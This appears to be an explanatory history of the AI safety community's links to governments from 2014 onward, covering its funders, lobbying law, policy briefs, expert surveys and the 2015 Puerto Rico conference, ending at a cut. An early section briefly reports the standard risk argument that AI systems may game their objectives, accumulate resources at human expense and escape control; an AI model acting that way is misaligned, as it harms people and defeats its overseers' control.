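# How the AI safety community's links to governments developed, 2014 to 2026

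## Who makes up the AI safety community and how groups influence governments

The AI safety community is a loose network of researchers, nonprofits, funders and campaigners whose main concern is severe or catastrophic harm from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). In 2014 its members wrote mostly for small journals and academic workshops, and reached governments through a few policy briefs. By 2026 its organisations were testifying before legislatures, placing staff in public offices, lobbying for bills and helping to fund election campaigns.

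The AI safety field is still small. Its organisations had about 400 full-time workers in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025, according to rough headcounts. More than half of the increase was in policy, governance and advocacy, which grew from about 100 people to 500. The headcounts include some government staff but exclude academics who work on AI safety outside any safety organisation.

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces the field's ideas to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety organisations. The central worry is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work humans can. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) sets out the usual argument. As systems become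 more capable, they will pursue longer-term goals with less supervision. Developers already struggle to specify goals correctly, and some systems learn to score well in ways nobody intended. Since money, computing power and other resources help with almost any goal, a capable system with the wrong goal would tend to accumulate them at human expense. The worst outcomes, known as existential risks, are human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential.

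Members of the community disagree about how likely AI is to escape human control. Yudkowsky expects any superintelligence built with current methods to escape control and kill everyone, while Bostrom argues for preparing early because the best and worst outcomes are so far apart. Others worry more about people using AI for bioterrorism or cyberattacks.

Much of the community's money and staff has come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with a given amount of money or effort. Its largest funder has long been the foundation Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in late 2025. Many people in AI safety have no tie to the movement, but opponents often treat the two as the same. Forlini (2026) reported in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that by September 2026 the Trump administration was attacking effective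 altruism for promoting AI "doom".

### Disputed borders

Some of the community's best-known members work at AI companies. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) set much of the field's early technical agenda, and its lead author, Dario Amodei, now runs Anthropic, one of the leading AI developers. People who take these jobs usually argue that safety work requires access to frontier models, the most capable of their time, and some influence over how companies train them. Critics see a conflict of interest. Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the effective altruism movement has grown too close to AI companies to lead the opposition to them.

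The overlap makes it hard to separate the groups' influence. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to the politics of AI, lists Anthropic's political money under "AI Safety" and that of OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, under "Tech Right". This is a reasonable way to sort campaign spending, since the two sides backed different policies, but it means that a large part of the money counted as "AI Safety" comes from a company with a commercial stake in regulation.

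The boundary between AI safety and AI ethics is also contested. Ethics researchers study harms that AI systems already cause, such as biased decisions, invasions of privacy and automated choices for which nobody is accountable. Safety researchers tend to trace problems to badly specified objectives, while ethics researchers tend to trace them to institutions that have built old inequalities into software. Roytburg and Miller describe two standing complaints. Ethics researchers say that speculation about extinction draws money, talent and attention away from people whom AI is harming now. Researchers on the engineering side reply that calls for justice or inclusion are often too vague to build into a system.

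In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) argue that the AI safety field discounts harms to particular groups, above all Black people. As evidence, they quote Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the safety nonprofit Future of Life Institute, who was asked about present dangers such as biometric surveillance and answered that after extinction "all these other issues cease to even matter". They also sorted 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences and found that safety research grew from 0.5% of the total in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, overtaking ethics. Only 11% of the safety papers mentioned direct harms to society, against 78% of the ethics papers. The growth figure is informative, but some of the gap in mentions of harm results from the study's method, which assigned each paper to a single field and defined ethics as research on harms to people and groups.

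Other studies found the same separation using different methods. Roytburg and Miller mapped co-authorship and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one community. Yet about half of the authors with two or more papers had used vocabulary from both fields, which suggests the two are less separate than the 83.1% figure implies. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, classed 95.4% of 3,555 papers as disengaged from the other side. Many of these papers probably just don't mention the other side, as one would expect of technical papers in any field. Only 32 papers aimed to discredit the other side.

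Harding and Kirk-Giannini propose that any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI should count as AI safety, including work on bias and privacy. They also propose that political discussions of AI safety should include researchers who work on these problems alongside those who focus on catastrophe. They concede that the field often uses a narrower definition centred on catastrophe. The narrower definition is more useful for a history of political influence because it identifies the people who shared funders, organisations and a set of requests to governments.

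### Six ways to reach a government

Political scientists use the term "epistemic community" for a network of recognised experts with a claim to knowledge that policymakers need. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) applies the idea to AI and lists five conditions under which such networks tend to succeed: the issue is uncertain and prominent; the experts have access to decision-makers; the policy field is coherent; the experts get involved early, or while the questions are still technical; and they are more credible and united than their rivals. Several of these conditions are harder to meet once a bill has organised opponents. At that point a group needs votes in a legislature, which expertise alone may not win.

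The community's methods fall into six forms, listed here from the least direct to the most direct:

1. Publishing research. Safety researchers have, for example, proposed licensing AI models according to the computing power used to train them.
2. Giving expert evidence. In July 2023 Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, testified about AI risks before a US Senate subcommittee.
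3. Placing staff. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a US nonprofit, runs a policy fellowship: it pays experts' salaries while they work in congressional offices, federal agencies or think tanks.
4. Lobbying for a bill. The Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, wrote a Responsible AI Act and urged Congress to adopt it. The text is one of several rival safety proposals that ethanelasky (2026), in *On exporting agency to Washington, DC*, lists.
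5. Mobilising the public. PauseAI, a campaign founded in 2023, holds street protests and asks supporters to contact their representatives. Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, who founded a similar group, considers this kind of work very underfunded compared with the rest of the field.
6. Spending on elections. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit whose network backed candidates of both parties in the 2026 midterms, according to Gage.

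### What US law allows

An American group's choice among these methods depends heavily on its tax status. Many AI safety nonprofits are charities under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, so their donors can deduct gifts from taxable income. In exchange, a charity may not take part in a campaign for or against any candidate, and lobbying may form "no substantial part" of its activities (Chung 2024, *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)*).

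The legal meaning of lobbying is narrower than the everyday one. It covers attempts to influence legislation by approaching legislators or urging the public to do so. It generally excludes testimony that a legislature has officially requested, nonpartisan research, discussion of broad social issues that avoids specific legislation, and contact with government agencies about matters other than legislation. A charity can therefore spend its whole budget on studies and invited testimony without coming near the legal limit on lobbying. Public campaigning is riskier because, as Chung notes, an article appealing to the public to react to a general policy position can count as lobbying even if it names no bill.

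Private foundations, which get their money from a few sources, face stricter rules. They must generally pay a 20% tax on anything they spend on lobbying, so they have reason to prefer grants for research and education.

By default, there is no fixed figure for how much lobbying is "substantial". The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, looks at all the circumstances, including the hours that staff and volunteers put in. Charities other than churches and private foundations can instead choose a spending test under section 501(h). The test allows a charity to spend on lobbying up to 20% of the first $500,000 of its yearly spending on its exempt purposes, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the rest, up to $1 million in total. At most a quarter of the allowance may go on appeals to the public, which the law calls grassroots lobbying. The IRS's *Measuring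 lobbying activity* confirms the rates and the $1 million cap, and Chung gives the separate scale for public appeals.

For a charity that spends $5 million a year, the sums are:

| Part of yearly spending | Rate, all lobbying | Allowance | Rate, public appeals | Allowance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First $500,000 | 20% | $100,000 | 5% | $25,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 15% | $75,000 | 3.75% | $18,750 |
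| Next $500,000 | 10% | $50,000 | 2.5% | $12,500 |
| Remaining $3.5 million | 5% | $175,000 | 1.25% | $43,750 |
| Total | | $400,000 | | $100,000 |

The $100,000 sits inside the $400,000. A charity that makes no public appeals may spend the full $400,000 on approaching legislators directly.

The scale lets small charities spend a larger share of their budgets on lobbying. The limit is 20% for a charity with a $500,000 budget, 8% for the $5 million charity, and only 2% for a $50 million charity, because the allowance stops growing once spending reaches $17 million. The test also counts only spending, so the work of unpaid volunteers doesn't use up the allowance. A charity that overspends pays a 25% tax on the excess, and it loses its exemption if it normally exceeds either limit by more than 50%, which the IRS generally judges over four years. Even so, Chung cites a 2012 estimate that fewer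 than 2% of eligible charities had chosen the test.

These limits affect AI safety groups. In a 2024 forum reply, a member of MIRI's communications team wrote that charity status limited the organisation's work in Washington. The standard remedy is a second organisation under section 501(c)(4), the category for "social welfare" groups. Such a group may lobby without limit in pursuit of its purpose. It may also work for or against candidates, provided it remains "primarily engaged" in promoting social welfare, in the words of an IRS ruling. Its donors generally get no tax deduction, but it need not name them publicly. When the Supreme Court upheld the limit on charities in 1983, it reasoned that Congress had merely declined to subsidise lobbying and that a group could divide its work between two bodies. The Center for AI Safety, a research charity in San Francisco, has a separate Action Fund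 for this purpose.

Large-scale election spending usually goes through a super PAC, a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not give money to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. An ordinary political action committee (PAC) can accept at most $5,000 a year from an individual. Super PACs date from 2010, when federal courts reasoned that spending independent of a candidate poses no risk of corruption, according to the Congressional Research Service's *PACs and Super PACs in Federal Election Campaigns* (2024).

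| | 501(c)(3) charity | 501(c)(4) group | Super PAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax deduction for donors | Yes | Generally no | No |
| Lobbying on bills | Limited | Unlimited | Not its purpose |
| Spending for or against candidates | Forbidden | Allowed if not the main activity | Unlimited, if independent |
| Public disclosure of donors | Not required, except for private foundations | Not required | Required |

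A super PAC must report its donors, but the Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections* warns that the original source of the money may stay hidden. For instance, if a 501(c)(4) group gives to a super PAC, the public filing may show only the group's name.

### British and European rules

Britain sets no percentage limit on lobbying by charities. The Charity Commission, the regulator for England and Wales, lets a charity campaign for a change in the law if this serves its charitable purpose, but a charity cannot exist for political purposes or support a party or candidate. A group that wants to campaign full time can register as an ordinary company and give up the tax advantages. The statutory register of lobbyists covers only consultants who approach ministers or the most senior civil servants for paying clients, so a nonprofit's own staff do not have to register. British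 law also caps what outside groups may spend before a general election, which leaves little room for anything like a super PAC.

The European Union relies on disclosure through its Transparency Register, which the Parliament, the Council and the Commission run together. The register does not limit how much an organisation can lobby. Registered organisations list their aims, their finances and the laws they are trying to influence, and nonprofits must also name their main sources of funding. Registration is formally voluntary, but without it a group cannot meet a commissioner or get a long-term pass to the Parliament's buildings.

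## 2014: research papers, workshops and a few policy briefs

Four organisations did most of the field's work on AI in 2014, and two of them had only just started. MIRI, in Berkeley, California, raised $1,237,557 in donations that year. Peter Thiel's foundation gave about $250,000 of that, and Jed McCaleb, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur, gave about $105,000. MIRI had one full-time technical researcher at the start of 2014 and four by the following March, according to its *2014 review* (2015). The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which Bostrom founded at Oxford University in 2005, put its yearly budget at about £700,000 in April 2014, enough for 12 staff, nine of them researchers (FHI, 2014). The two organisations together had about $2.4 million a year at the exchange rate of the time.

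The astronomer Martin Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn announced Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in 2012, when it had no premises or long-term funding, according to *Update on the establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study of Existential Risk* (2013). Its first executive director, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, was FHI's administrator, and the two institutes applied for grants together. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) followed in 2014. Neither CSER nor FLI seems to have had its own researchers by that June, since MIRI's *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014) proposed leaving strategy research to FHI, "plus CSER and FLI if they hire researchers".

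MIRI concentrated on mathematics. It left most public outreach, and most contact with grantmakers and policymakers, to the other three.

### Where the papers appeared

MIRI published many of its papers from these years as its own technical reports. Its publication list also includes papers in the proceedings of the annual AGI conference and at workshops of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the main American society of AI researchers. A few appeared in journals such as *Physica Scripta*, *Topoi* and *Communications of the ACM*.

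*Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024) describes an FHI conference in January 2011 at which Demis Hassabis, from the newly founded DeepMind, gave a talk. In December 2012 FHI hosted the AGI conference in Oxford and a second meeting on AGI's impacts, and in September 2013 Stuart Russell gave the keynote at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI. FHI dealt with policy people less often. One early case was a day-long workshop it held with the Policy Foresight Programme in July 2008.

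Few people read the academic papers. In 2014 the *Journal of Experimental & Theoretical Artificial Intelligence* published a special issue, *Risks of General Artificial Intelligence*, with nine articles. The journal's impact factor was 0.527, meaning a recent article averaged about one citation every two years. By June 2015 none of the nine articles had more than two citations, and five had fewer than 200 views on the publisher's website. The one widely viewed article was Steve Omohundro's, on autonomous technology, with 17,559 views.

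Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, published the same year, reached far more people. It began as the AI chapter of a book on existential risk that he started in 2009, and the chapter grew until it became a separate project. FHI circulated an early manuscript at its 2011 conference. In its review, MIRI called the book the best available summary of the problem MIRI existed to solve. It also said that public attention to AI risk had grown enormously in 2014, mostly through other people's efforts, and named Bostrom, Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. Sandberg writes that FHI's funding rose substantially after the book's success.

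### Why most of the effort went to research

MIRI's leaders chose research deliberately, and they explained their reasons at a meeting in October 2013. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell who later led Open Philanthropy, called the meeting to hear the case for MIRI's strategy. He, Dario Amodei and the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt had often complained to one another that the strategy was bad. MIRI (2014) published the transcript.

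Yudkowsky said that civilisation "doesn't seem to be handling AI friendliness on its own", and he did not expect that to change. ("Friendly AI" was MIRI's term for advanced AI that reliably acts in human interests.) He also had little hope that MIRI could make a careless AI project's system safe by handing it results decades later. He thought safety had to shape a system's design from the beginning, so only a project that was already very worried about safety could use MIRI's work. He therefore cared more about gathering people to do the research than about gathering people to influence others.

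Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's director, was less certain of this picture and had more practical reasons for MIRI to do technical work. He thought nobody else would start it, and he expected some strategic insights to come only from trying to design safe systems. Technical problems also attracted stronger thinkers than strategy papers did, and those people could then be drawn into strategy. Academics took technical work more seriously, too. Meanwhile, other groups, including FHI, had taken over the strategy research and community-building that had filled most of MIRI's earlier years.

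His visitors were not convinced. Steinhardt doubted that mathematicians had the best skills for the job. He also saw a trade-off between technical work and outreach. With more technical work, safety researchers could add safety later in a system's development, while building it in from the start would take less technical work but "much more outreach". If he was right, Yudkowsky's own view of the problem was a reason to put more effort into outreach. Amodei questioned whether AI had to be safe at every level. He thought a system could be safe as a whole even if it contained a visual module that nobody fully understood.

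By June 2014 Muehlhauser believed that events had supported his view. He reported that, after outreach by FHI, CSER, FLI and Russell, AI researchers were starting to ask what they and their students could do about the problem, and MIRI wanted to have an answer ready. This was a sensible reason to write a research agenda, but it had no bearing on what a government should do. MIRI took up that question in earnest only in 2023, when it began moving towards governance and public communication (MIRI, 2024).

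In its first years, FHI had to produce papers that other academics recognised, and Sandberg recalls doing less relevant research just to pay the bills. But about 60% of FHI's funding between 2005 and 2016 came from the Oxford Martin School, which pressed its institutes to show how their research could change the world and was happy to support policy outreach. That probably helps explain why the field's policy writing in 2014 came from Oxford and not from California.

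### MIRI's study of how policymakers might handle AGI

MIRI had made one attempt to study governments. In 2013 it asked Jonah Sinick, a researcher, to look at how policymakers had dealt with comparable problems in the past. The answer mattered for setting priorities: if governments were likely to manage AGI well by themselves, outsiders could put their effort elsewhere. MIRI's *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?* lists six features that would make a historical case a useful analogy:

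1. The threat may arrive at a somewhat unpredictable time.
2. The world has very little experience with it.
3. A good outcome may require difficult global coordination.
4. Adequate preparation may take a lot of careful work in advance.
5. Policymakers have strong personal incentives to solve the problem.
6. Failure would be a global disaster, and success would benefit people everywhere.

Most of the cases did badly on this list. Climate change failed the fifth test because its worst effects will fall on poor people in poor countries more than on the officials making the decisions. Sinick and Muehlhauser also judged its expected damage to be far smaller than that from AGI. Geomagnetic storms, which can damage satellites and power grids, were too small a risk. Sinick found damage estimates from $30 million to $30 billion a year, and even the top figure comes to $1.5 trillion over 50 years,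 compared with about $13 trillion in American losses from the 2008 financial crisis. Global coordination eradicated smallpox, but people had known that disease for millennia.

The 2008 financial crisis fitted best, though imperfectly. Its timing was hard to predict. Preventing it would have required many actors to coordinate, though mainly within one country. It harmed a very broad range of people, including many in power, who therefore had some reason to prevent it. But such crises were not new, some of the people responsible had collected large bonuses, and Sinick could not tell how much advance preparation would have been necessary.

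Sinick thought that the reasons for failure in the financial crisis might also apply to AI. Senior officials had been overconfident and had neglected unlikely disasters. For example, they ignored warnings from Brooksley Born, a US financial regulator, about excessive borrowing. Some of the risks fell outside every agency's remit, so each could assume that another would act. Sinick concluded that the crisis was a "small but significant challenge" to the view that policymakers would deal successfully with AI risk.

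The evidence for even this modest conclusion was thin. Sinick's account of the crisis relied on a single book, *After the Music Stopped* by the economist Alan Blinder. MIRI called the investigation shallow, published it early to get comments, and said it could not yet draw confident conclusions. Cyberwarfare, the Cuban missile crisis and the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) that damaged the ozone layer got even less attention. The CFC case is the most serious gap. Governments may have acted surprisingly fast on CFCs, which would count against the pessimistic reading, but Sinick had summarised only the first 100 pages of one book about the case.

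### The September 2014 brief

*Unprecedented Technological Risks* (2014), a twelve-page brief from the Future of Humanity Institute, was the most ambitious policy text of the year. Seven people wrote it, including Bostrom, Ó hÉigeartaigh and the philosophers Nick Beckstead, Toby Ord and William MacAskill. Two of the seven worked for the Global Priorities Project, a policy group linked to effective altruism. The brief covered four technologies: synthetic biology, geoengineering (deliberate changes to the climate), distributed manufacturing (such as 3D printing of weapons) and AGI.

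They described two dangers from AGI. A country or group that controlled a highly advanced system might gain a decisive advantage over all others. An AGI might also take unexpected and destructive actions as steps toward completing its task.

The brief contains 16 proposals, and the first seven were for early action. To learn more about the risks, a government or international agency could:

- pay scientists and engineers to report on possible dangers from their own fields;
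- add these risks to its risk registers and to horizon scanning, the systematic search for emerging threats and opportunities;
- commission an independent review, on the model of the Stern Review of the economics of climate change, which the British government had published in 2006.

To make institutions safer, it could:

- make new governance bodies answerable for the needs of future generations;
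- promote a safety culture like that of the nuclear industry;
- set up a contact point where scientists and engineers could report safety concerns anonymously, covering accidents as well as malicious acts;
- require research institutes in dangerous fields to insure themselves against catastrophic accidents.

The insurance proposal was the most inventive. An institute doing risky work would pay higher premiums, which would give it a reason to choose safer projects and improve its procedures. But an insurer would have to price events that had never happened, and according to the brief itself, past frequencies could not give their probability. An insurer also couldn't pay out after a disaster on the scale discussed in the brief. The scheme might have worked better for moderate laboratory accidents.

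The nine longer-term proposals mostly concerned biology. They included screening orders for synthetic DNA, funding vaccines that could be adapted quickly to new diseases, and creating a central register of researchers in the most dangerous fields. Others were more general, such as forecasting through prediction markets and government oversight of publicly funded high-risk research. Only one of the 16 proposals was specifically about AI, the technology that MIRI and much of FHI worried about most. It was a subsidy for safe virtual environments, so that developers would test new systems there by default.

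### The $200 billion estimate

To show that the risks deserved money, Beckstead and his co-authors estimated what it would be worth to insure the world against technological catastrophe. They arrived at "at least $200 billion each year". The steps were:

1. World output was $70 trillion a year. Assume that it never grows, and discount the future at 3% a year. All future output is then worth $70 trillion ÷ 0.03, or about $2,333 trillion, which they rounded down to $2,000 trillion.
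2. Put the chance of a technological catastrophe at 10% over the century. Spread evenly, this is 0.1% a year.
3. Suppose that the catastrophe destroys a tenth of the value of civilisation, or $200 trillion.
4. The expected loss is 0.1% of $200 trillion, or $200 billion a year.

As a formula, the yearly loss is p × d × Y ÷ (r − g), where p is the yearly chance of catastrophe, d the share of value destroyed, Y world output, r the discount rate and g the growth rate. Changing one assumption at a time, and leaving out the rounding, gives the following results:

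| Assumption changed | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|
| None | $233 billion |
| Chance of catastrophe is 1% a century | $23 billion |
| Output falls by a tenth for 20 years, then recovers fully | $104 billion |
| Discount rate is 5% | $140 billion |
| Output grows by 2% a year | $700 billion |
| Catastrophe destroys everything | $2.3 trillion |

The estimate was conservative about growth and about the size of the disaster, since it left out extinction, which would multiply the total by ten. The assumption that a tenth of all value would be lost permanently was less conservative. Europe and Japan recovered from the Second World War within decades, and a recovery in 20 years would cut the estimate by more than half.

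The 10% is the weakest number. It came from *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), an informal questionnaire given out at FHI's own conference on global catastrophes. Attendees probably worried more about such risks than other experts did. Sandberg and Bostrom said that readers should take the results "with a grain of salt", partly because they had left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero. They also didn't ask about technological catastrophe as a single category. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that an engineered pandemic would kill at least a billion people before 2100, 10% for weapons based on molecular nanotechnology and 5% for superintelligent AI. The brief's "greater than ten percent" is a fair reading of those answers, but it is no more reliable than they are.

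Even if every input were right, $200 billion would be the value to the whole world of removing all the risk from all four technologies. A policy that removed one hundredth of the risk would be worth $2 billion. Britain produced roughly 4% of world output, so a British minister who counted only the benefit to Britain would value complete protection at about $8 billion. The brief noted in general terms that even a large country captures only a small part of the benefit. It gave no cost for any of its 16 proposals and no estimate of how much risk each would remove. The calculation therefore supports cheap steps such as an independent review, which would be worth paying for even on the lowest figure in the table, but it can't show whether compulsory insurance or a register of researchers would be worthwhile.

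The brief also gave reasons why governments had done so little. Safety from global catastrophe benefits everyone, so each country has a reason to leave the work to others. Politicians face short election cycles, and future generations can't vote. The costs of regulation fall on a few companies and regulators, while its benefits are spread across everyone and may be invisible when safety measures work. The brief called this "a typical case where lobbying is one-sided". That was a good prediction about industry's incentives, though it left out the possibility that an AI company would fund the other side, as Anthropic did in 2026. The brief was addressed to governments and proposed better-designed institutions as the remedy for one-sided lobbying, not an organisation to lobby for safety.

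### A chapter in a government report

Two months later, two of the authors reached a more official audience. On 19 November 2014 Sir Mark Walport, the British government's Chief Scientific Adviser, released his first annual report, on innovation and risk. The main text was *Innovation* (Walport and Craig, 2014). A companion volume of evidence from outside experts included the chapter *Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies* (Beckstead and Ord, 2014). The volume carried a disclaimer that its contents did not represent the policy of any government, so the chapter gave Beckstead and Ord access and some respectability but no endorsement.

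The report's main message, however, was in its title, *Innovation: Managing Risk, Not Avoiding It*. Walport cautioned readers about the "Pandora's box" argument that a new technology may have unforeseen consequences that threaten humanity. *Innovation and GM* (Royal Society of Biology, 2014) reported that he wanted people to be clear and specific instead.

Beckstead and Ord adjusted their tone accordingly, opening with the benefits of technology. Average British incomes had risen more than sevenfold in 150 years, and life expectancy had doubled. They then argued that the main threats to humanity's survival are man-made. Our species has lasted about 200,000 years, or 2,000 centuries. If nature had a 1 in 500 chance of wiping us out each century, the odds of surviving this long would be (1 − 1/500)^2000, or about 1.8%, so the true risk is probably lower. *Homo erectus* lasted about 1.8 million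 years, and the same reasoning suggests a natural risk below 1 in 5,000 a century. (They gave the odds of survival in this second case as under 2%, but the correct figure is 2.7%, which makes little difference.) Nuclear weapons, by contrast, had brought the world close to disaster within a few decades of their invention.

The chapter's calculation does not correct for a bias that Sandberg, Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković had described in 2010. Only a species that has survived can look back at its record, so a clean record is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

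Beckstead and Ord made much milder requests than the brief. They wanted the government to consider existential risks in its horizon scanning, foresight programmes and risk assessments, and in research aimed at policy. For engineered pathogens, they also asked for intelligence on possible misuse and regulation that could adapt as the field matured. They left out the brief's insurance requirement, reporting point, register of researchers and $200 billion figure. For AI, they asked for deeper investigation and a place in horizon scanning. An official could have agreed to all of this without writing a new rule. Such modest requests were probably realistic, because the expert evidence on AI would not have supported much more.

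### Twenty-nine replies and a sceptical panel

The chapter's best evidence of expert concern was a survey from 2012 and 2013, published in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016). Müller and Bostrom asked four groups when they expected "high-level machine intelligence", meaning a machine able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, and how good or bad it would be for humanity. Respondents gave probabilities, adding up to 100%, for five outcomes ranging from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

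| Group | Invited | Replied | Average chance given to "extremely bad" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attendees of a conference on the philosophy of AI | 88 | 43 | 18% |
| Attendees of two conferences on AGI | 111 | 72 | 24% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 250 | 26 | 6% |
| The 100 most-cited AI researchers | 100 | 29 | 8% |
| All | 549 | 170 | 18% |

Attendees of AGI conferences were three times as worried as the most-cited researchers. Beckstead and Ord quoted only the most-cited group, which was fair and gave a smaller number. That group's median estimates were a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2024, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2070.

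They warned readers not to take the estimates at face value. AI researchers are experts at building systems and have no special skill in predicting their effects on society. Past predictions about AI had a mixed record. The percentages expressed personal confidence and did not measure objective chance. Only 29 of the 100 researchers had replied, and they might not represent the field.

They wrongly attributed the 8% to "the median respondent". Müller and Bostrom's figures for outcomes are averages. If six of the 29 researchers had answered 40% and the other 23 had answered zero, the average would still have been about 8%. An official couldn't tell from the published average whether most leading researchers were slightly worried or a few were very worried.

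To check whether sceptics had chosen not to reply, Müller and Bostrom pressed 17 of the most-cited researchers who had not responded, and got two more answers. Both put high-level machine intelligence earlier than the group's median, but two answers are too few to settle the question. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who refused to take part, called the questionnaire biased and a waste of time.

The September brief had handled the same kind of evidence less carefully. It reported that leading AI researchers saw a 7% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, but did not mention the response rate. For its forecasts of when AGI would arrive, the text described a survey from 2012, but the footnote cited a different survey, of 35 people at FHI's 2011 conference. That sample was smaller and less independent than the one apparently intended.

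The AAAI's own panel had come to a different view. In 2008 the association's president, the Microsoft researcher Eric Horvitz, convened some of the best-known people in AI to consider the field's long-term future. They met at Asilomar in California in February 2009. In *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) reported "overall skepticism" about any large-scale loss of control and about an intelligence explosion, in which machines design ever more intelligent machines. The panel suggested telling the public how unlikely such outcomes were and focusing on nearer problems, such as privacy and criminal uses of AI. But its members also saw value in more research on verifying how complex systems behave, and some wanted a closer study of the intelligence explosion itself, both of which were close to what the safety community wanted.

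Beckstead and Ord compared the two sources and criticised the panel. They said it had included no one who held the concerns it was reviewing, had given no reasons for its scepticism, and had treated the concerns as coming from laypeople and science fiction. Its view of opinion in the field also looked out of date, given the survey and given that Russell, co-author of the leading AI textbook, had begun to speak publicly about existential risk. They concluded only that nobody could rule out a real danger, and that this justified looking into it further.

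These are good criticisms, particularly the second. Even so, a civil servant in 2014 could weigh a professional society's panel of prominent researchers against only 29 questionnaires, which some FHI researchers had collected and others were now citing. The survey had also supplied material for Bostrom's book. Officials had no broader poll of the field until 2017, when Katja Grace and colleagues got replies from 352 of the 1,634 researchers they contacted, as the blog Slate Star Codex reported.

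But opinion inside the field was already changing. About five years after the panel met, its co-chair Bart Selman gave a talk on the shift. In his slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, he recalled that his colleagues had found the early warnings too alarmist, and reported a change of sentiment among "a good fraction of AI researchers". His main explanation was that machine perception had finally started to work. In January 2015, two months after the chapter appeared, FLI brought AI researchers and the safety community together at a conference in Puerto Rico.

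## 2015 to 2018: open letters, expert testimony and the first AI governance group

### Puerto Rico and the open letter

FLI held its conference in San Juan from 2 to 5 January 2015, with money and organisational help from CSER and Jaan Tallinn. The organising committee included Eric Horvitz, Bart Selman, Stuart Russell, Google's research director Peter Norvig and the three founders of DeepMind, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015). Six years earlier, Horvitz and Selman had chaired the AAAI panel that doubted the danger. The organisers kept journalists out and asked participants not to repeat one another's remarks without permission.

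Much of the programme covered jobs, legal liability, and when AI might match human abilities. One afternoon session, "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", dealt directly with the safety community's main worry. Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and Elon Musk spoke, and Eliezer Yudkowsky sat on the panel with DeepMind's Shane Legg. None of the scheduled speakers or panellists at the conference held a government post.

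Shortly afterwards the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published an open letter calling for more research to make AI "robust and beneficial". More than 70 people had signed by 11 January. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) lists among the signatories Horvitz, Norvig, the DeepMind founders and Tom Dietterich, the AAAI's president, as well as Bostrom and Yudkowsky. FLI later counted over 8,000 signatures.

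The letter did not mention extinction, and its signatories asked nothing of any government. A researcher who worried only about unreliable self-driving cars could honestly sign it. The signatures are therefore weak evidence that the field feared a catastrophe, but much better evidence that safety had become a respectable research subject, which the community needed to recruit academics.

### What the first grants paid for

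Musk responded to the letter by pledging $10 million. FLI invited proposals, received nearly 300 and in July 2015 chose 37 projects to receive about $7 million (Kumar, 2015, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*). Open Philanthropy supplied $1,186,000 of this after concluding that good proposals would otherwise go unfunded. Its *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) described the programme as the first to explicitly offer mainstream academics grants for AI safety.

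Most of the projects were technical. Dietterich planned to build systems that detect situations their designers did not foresee and ask a human for help. Owain Evans wanted software to infer people's values from their choices even when they procrastinate or plan badly. The Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* also describes projects closer to government. Peter Asaro proposed a book on who should be liable when an autonomous system causes harm. Seth Baum proposed to model how people might build superintelligence and estimate how much measures such as a government safety requirement would help.

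The largest grant, $1.5 million, went to Bostrom for a joint Oxford and Cambridge centre. The centre was to develop "policies to be enacted by governments" and by industry, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Strategic Research Center for Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The applicants argued that policy on nuclear fission and other powerful technologies had often come after the technology was in use. They said safety strategies for superintelligence might take decades to carry out, so the work had to begin long before anyone could build it. FHI's Cecilia Tilli said in Oxford University's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) that the interest in the grants was allowing policy analysts to work in the field for the first time.

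Open Philanthropy thought that the competition's tight deadlines, small budgets and long application forms might have driven away some strong applicants. It also noticed that deep learning, the technique behind almost all later frontier models, was somewhat under-represented among the winners. Daniel Dewey, who helped run the competition, worked at FHI, which received the largest grant. But a review panel chose the winners, and the Open Philanthropy staff who attended its meeting were pleased with its choices.

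### A think tank in London and a side event in New York

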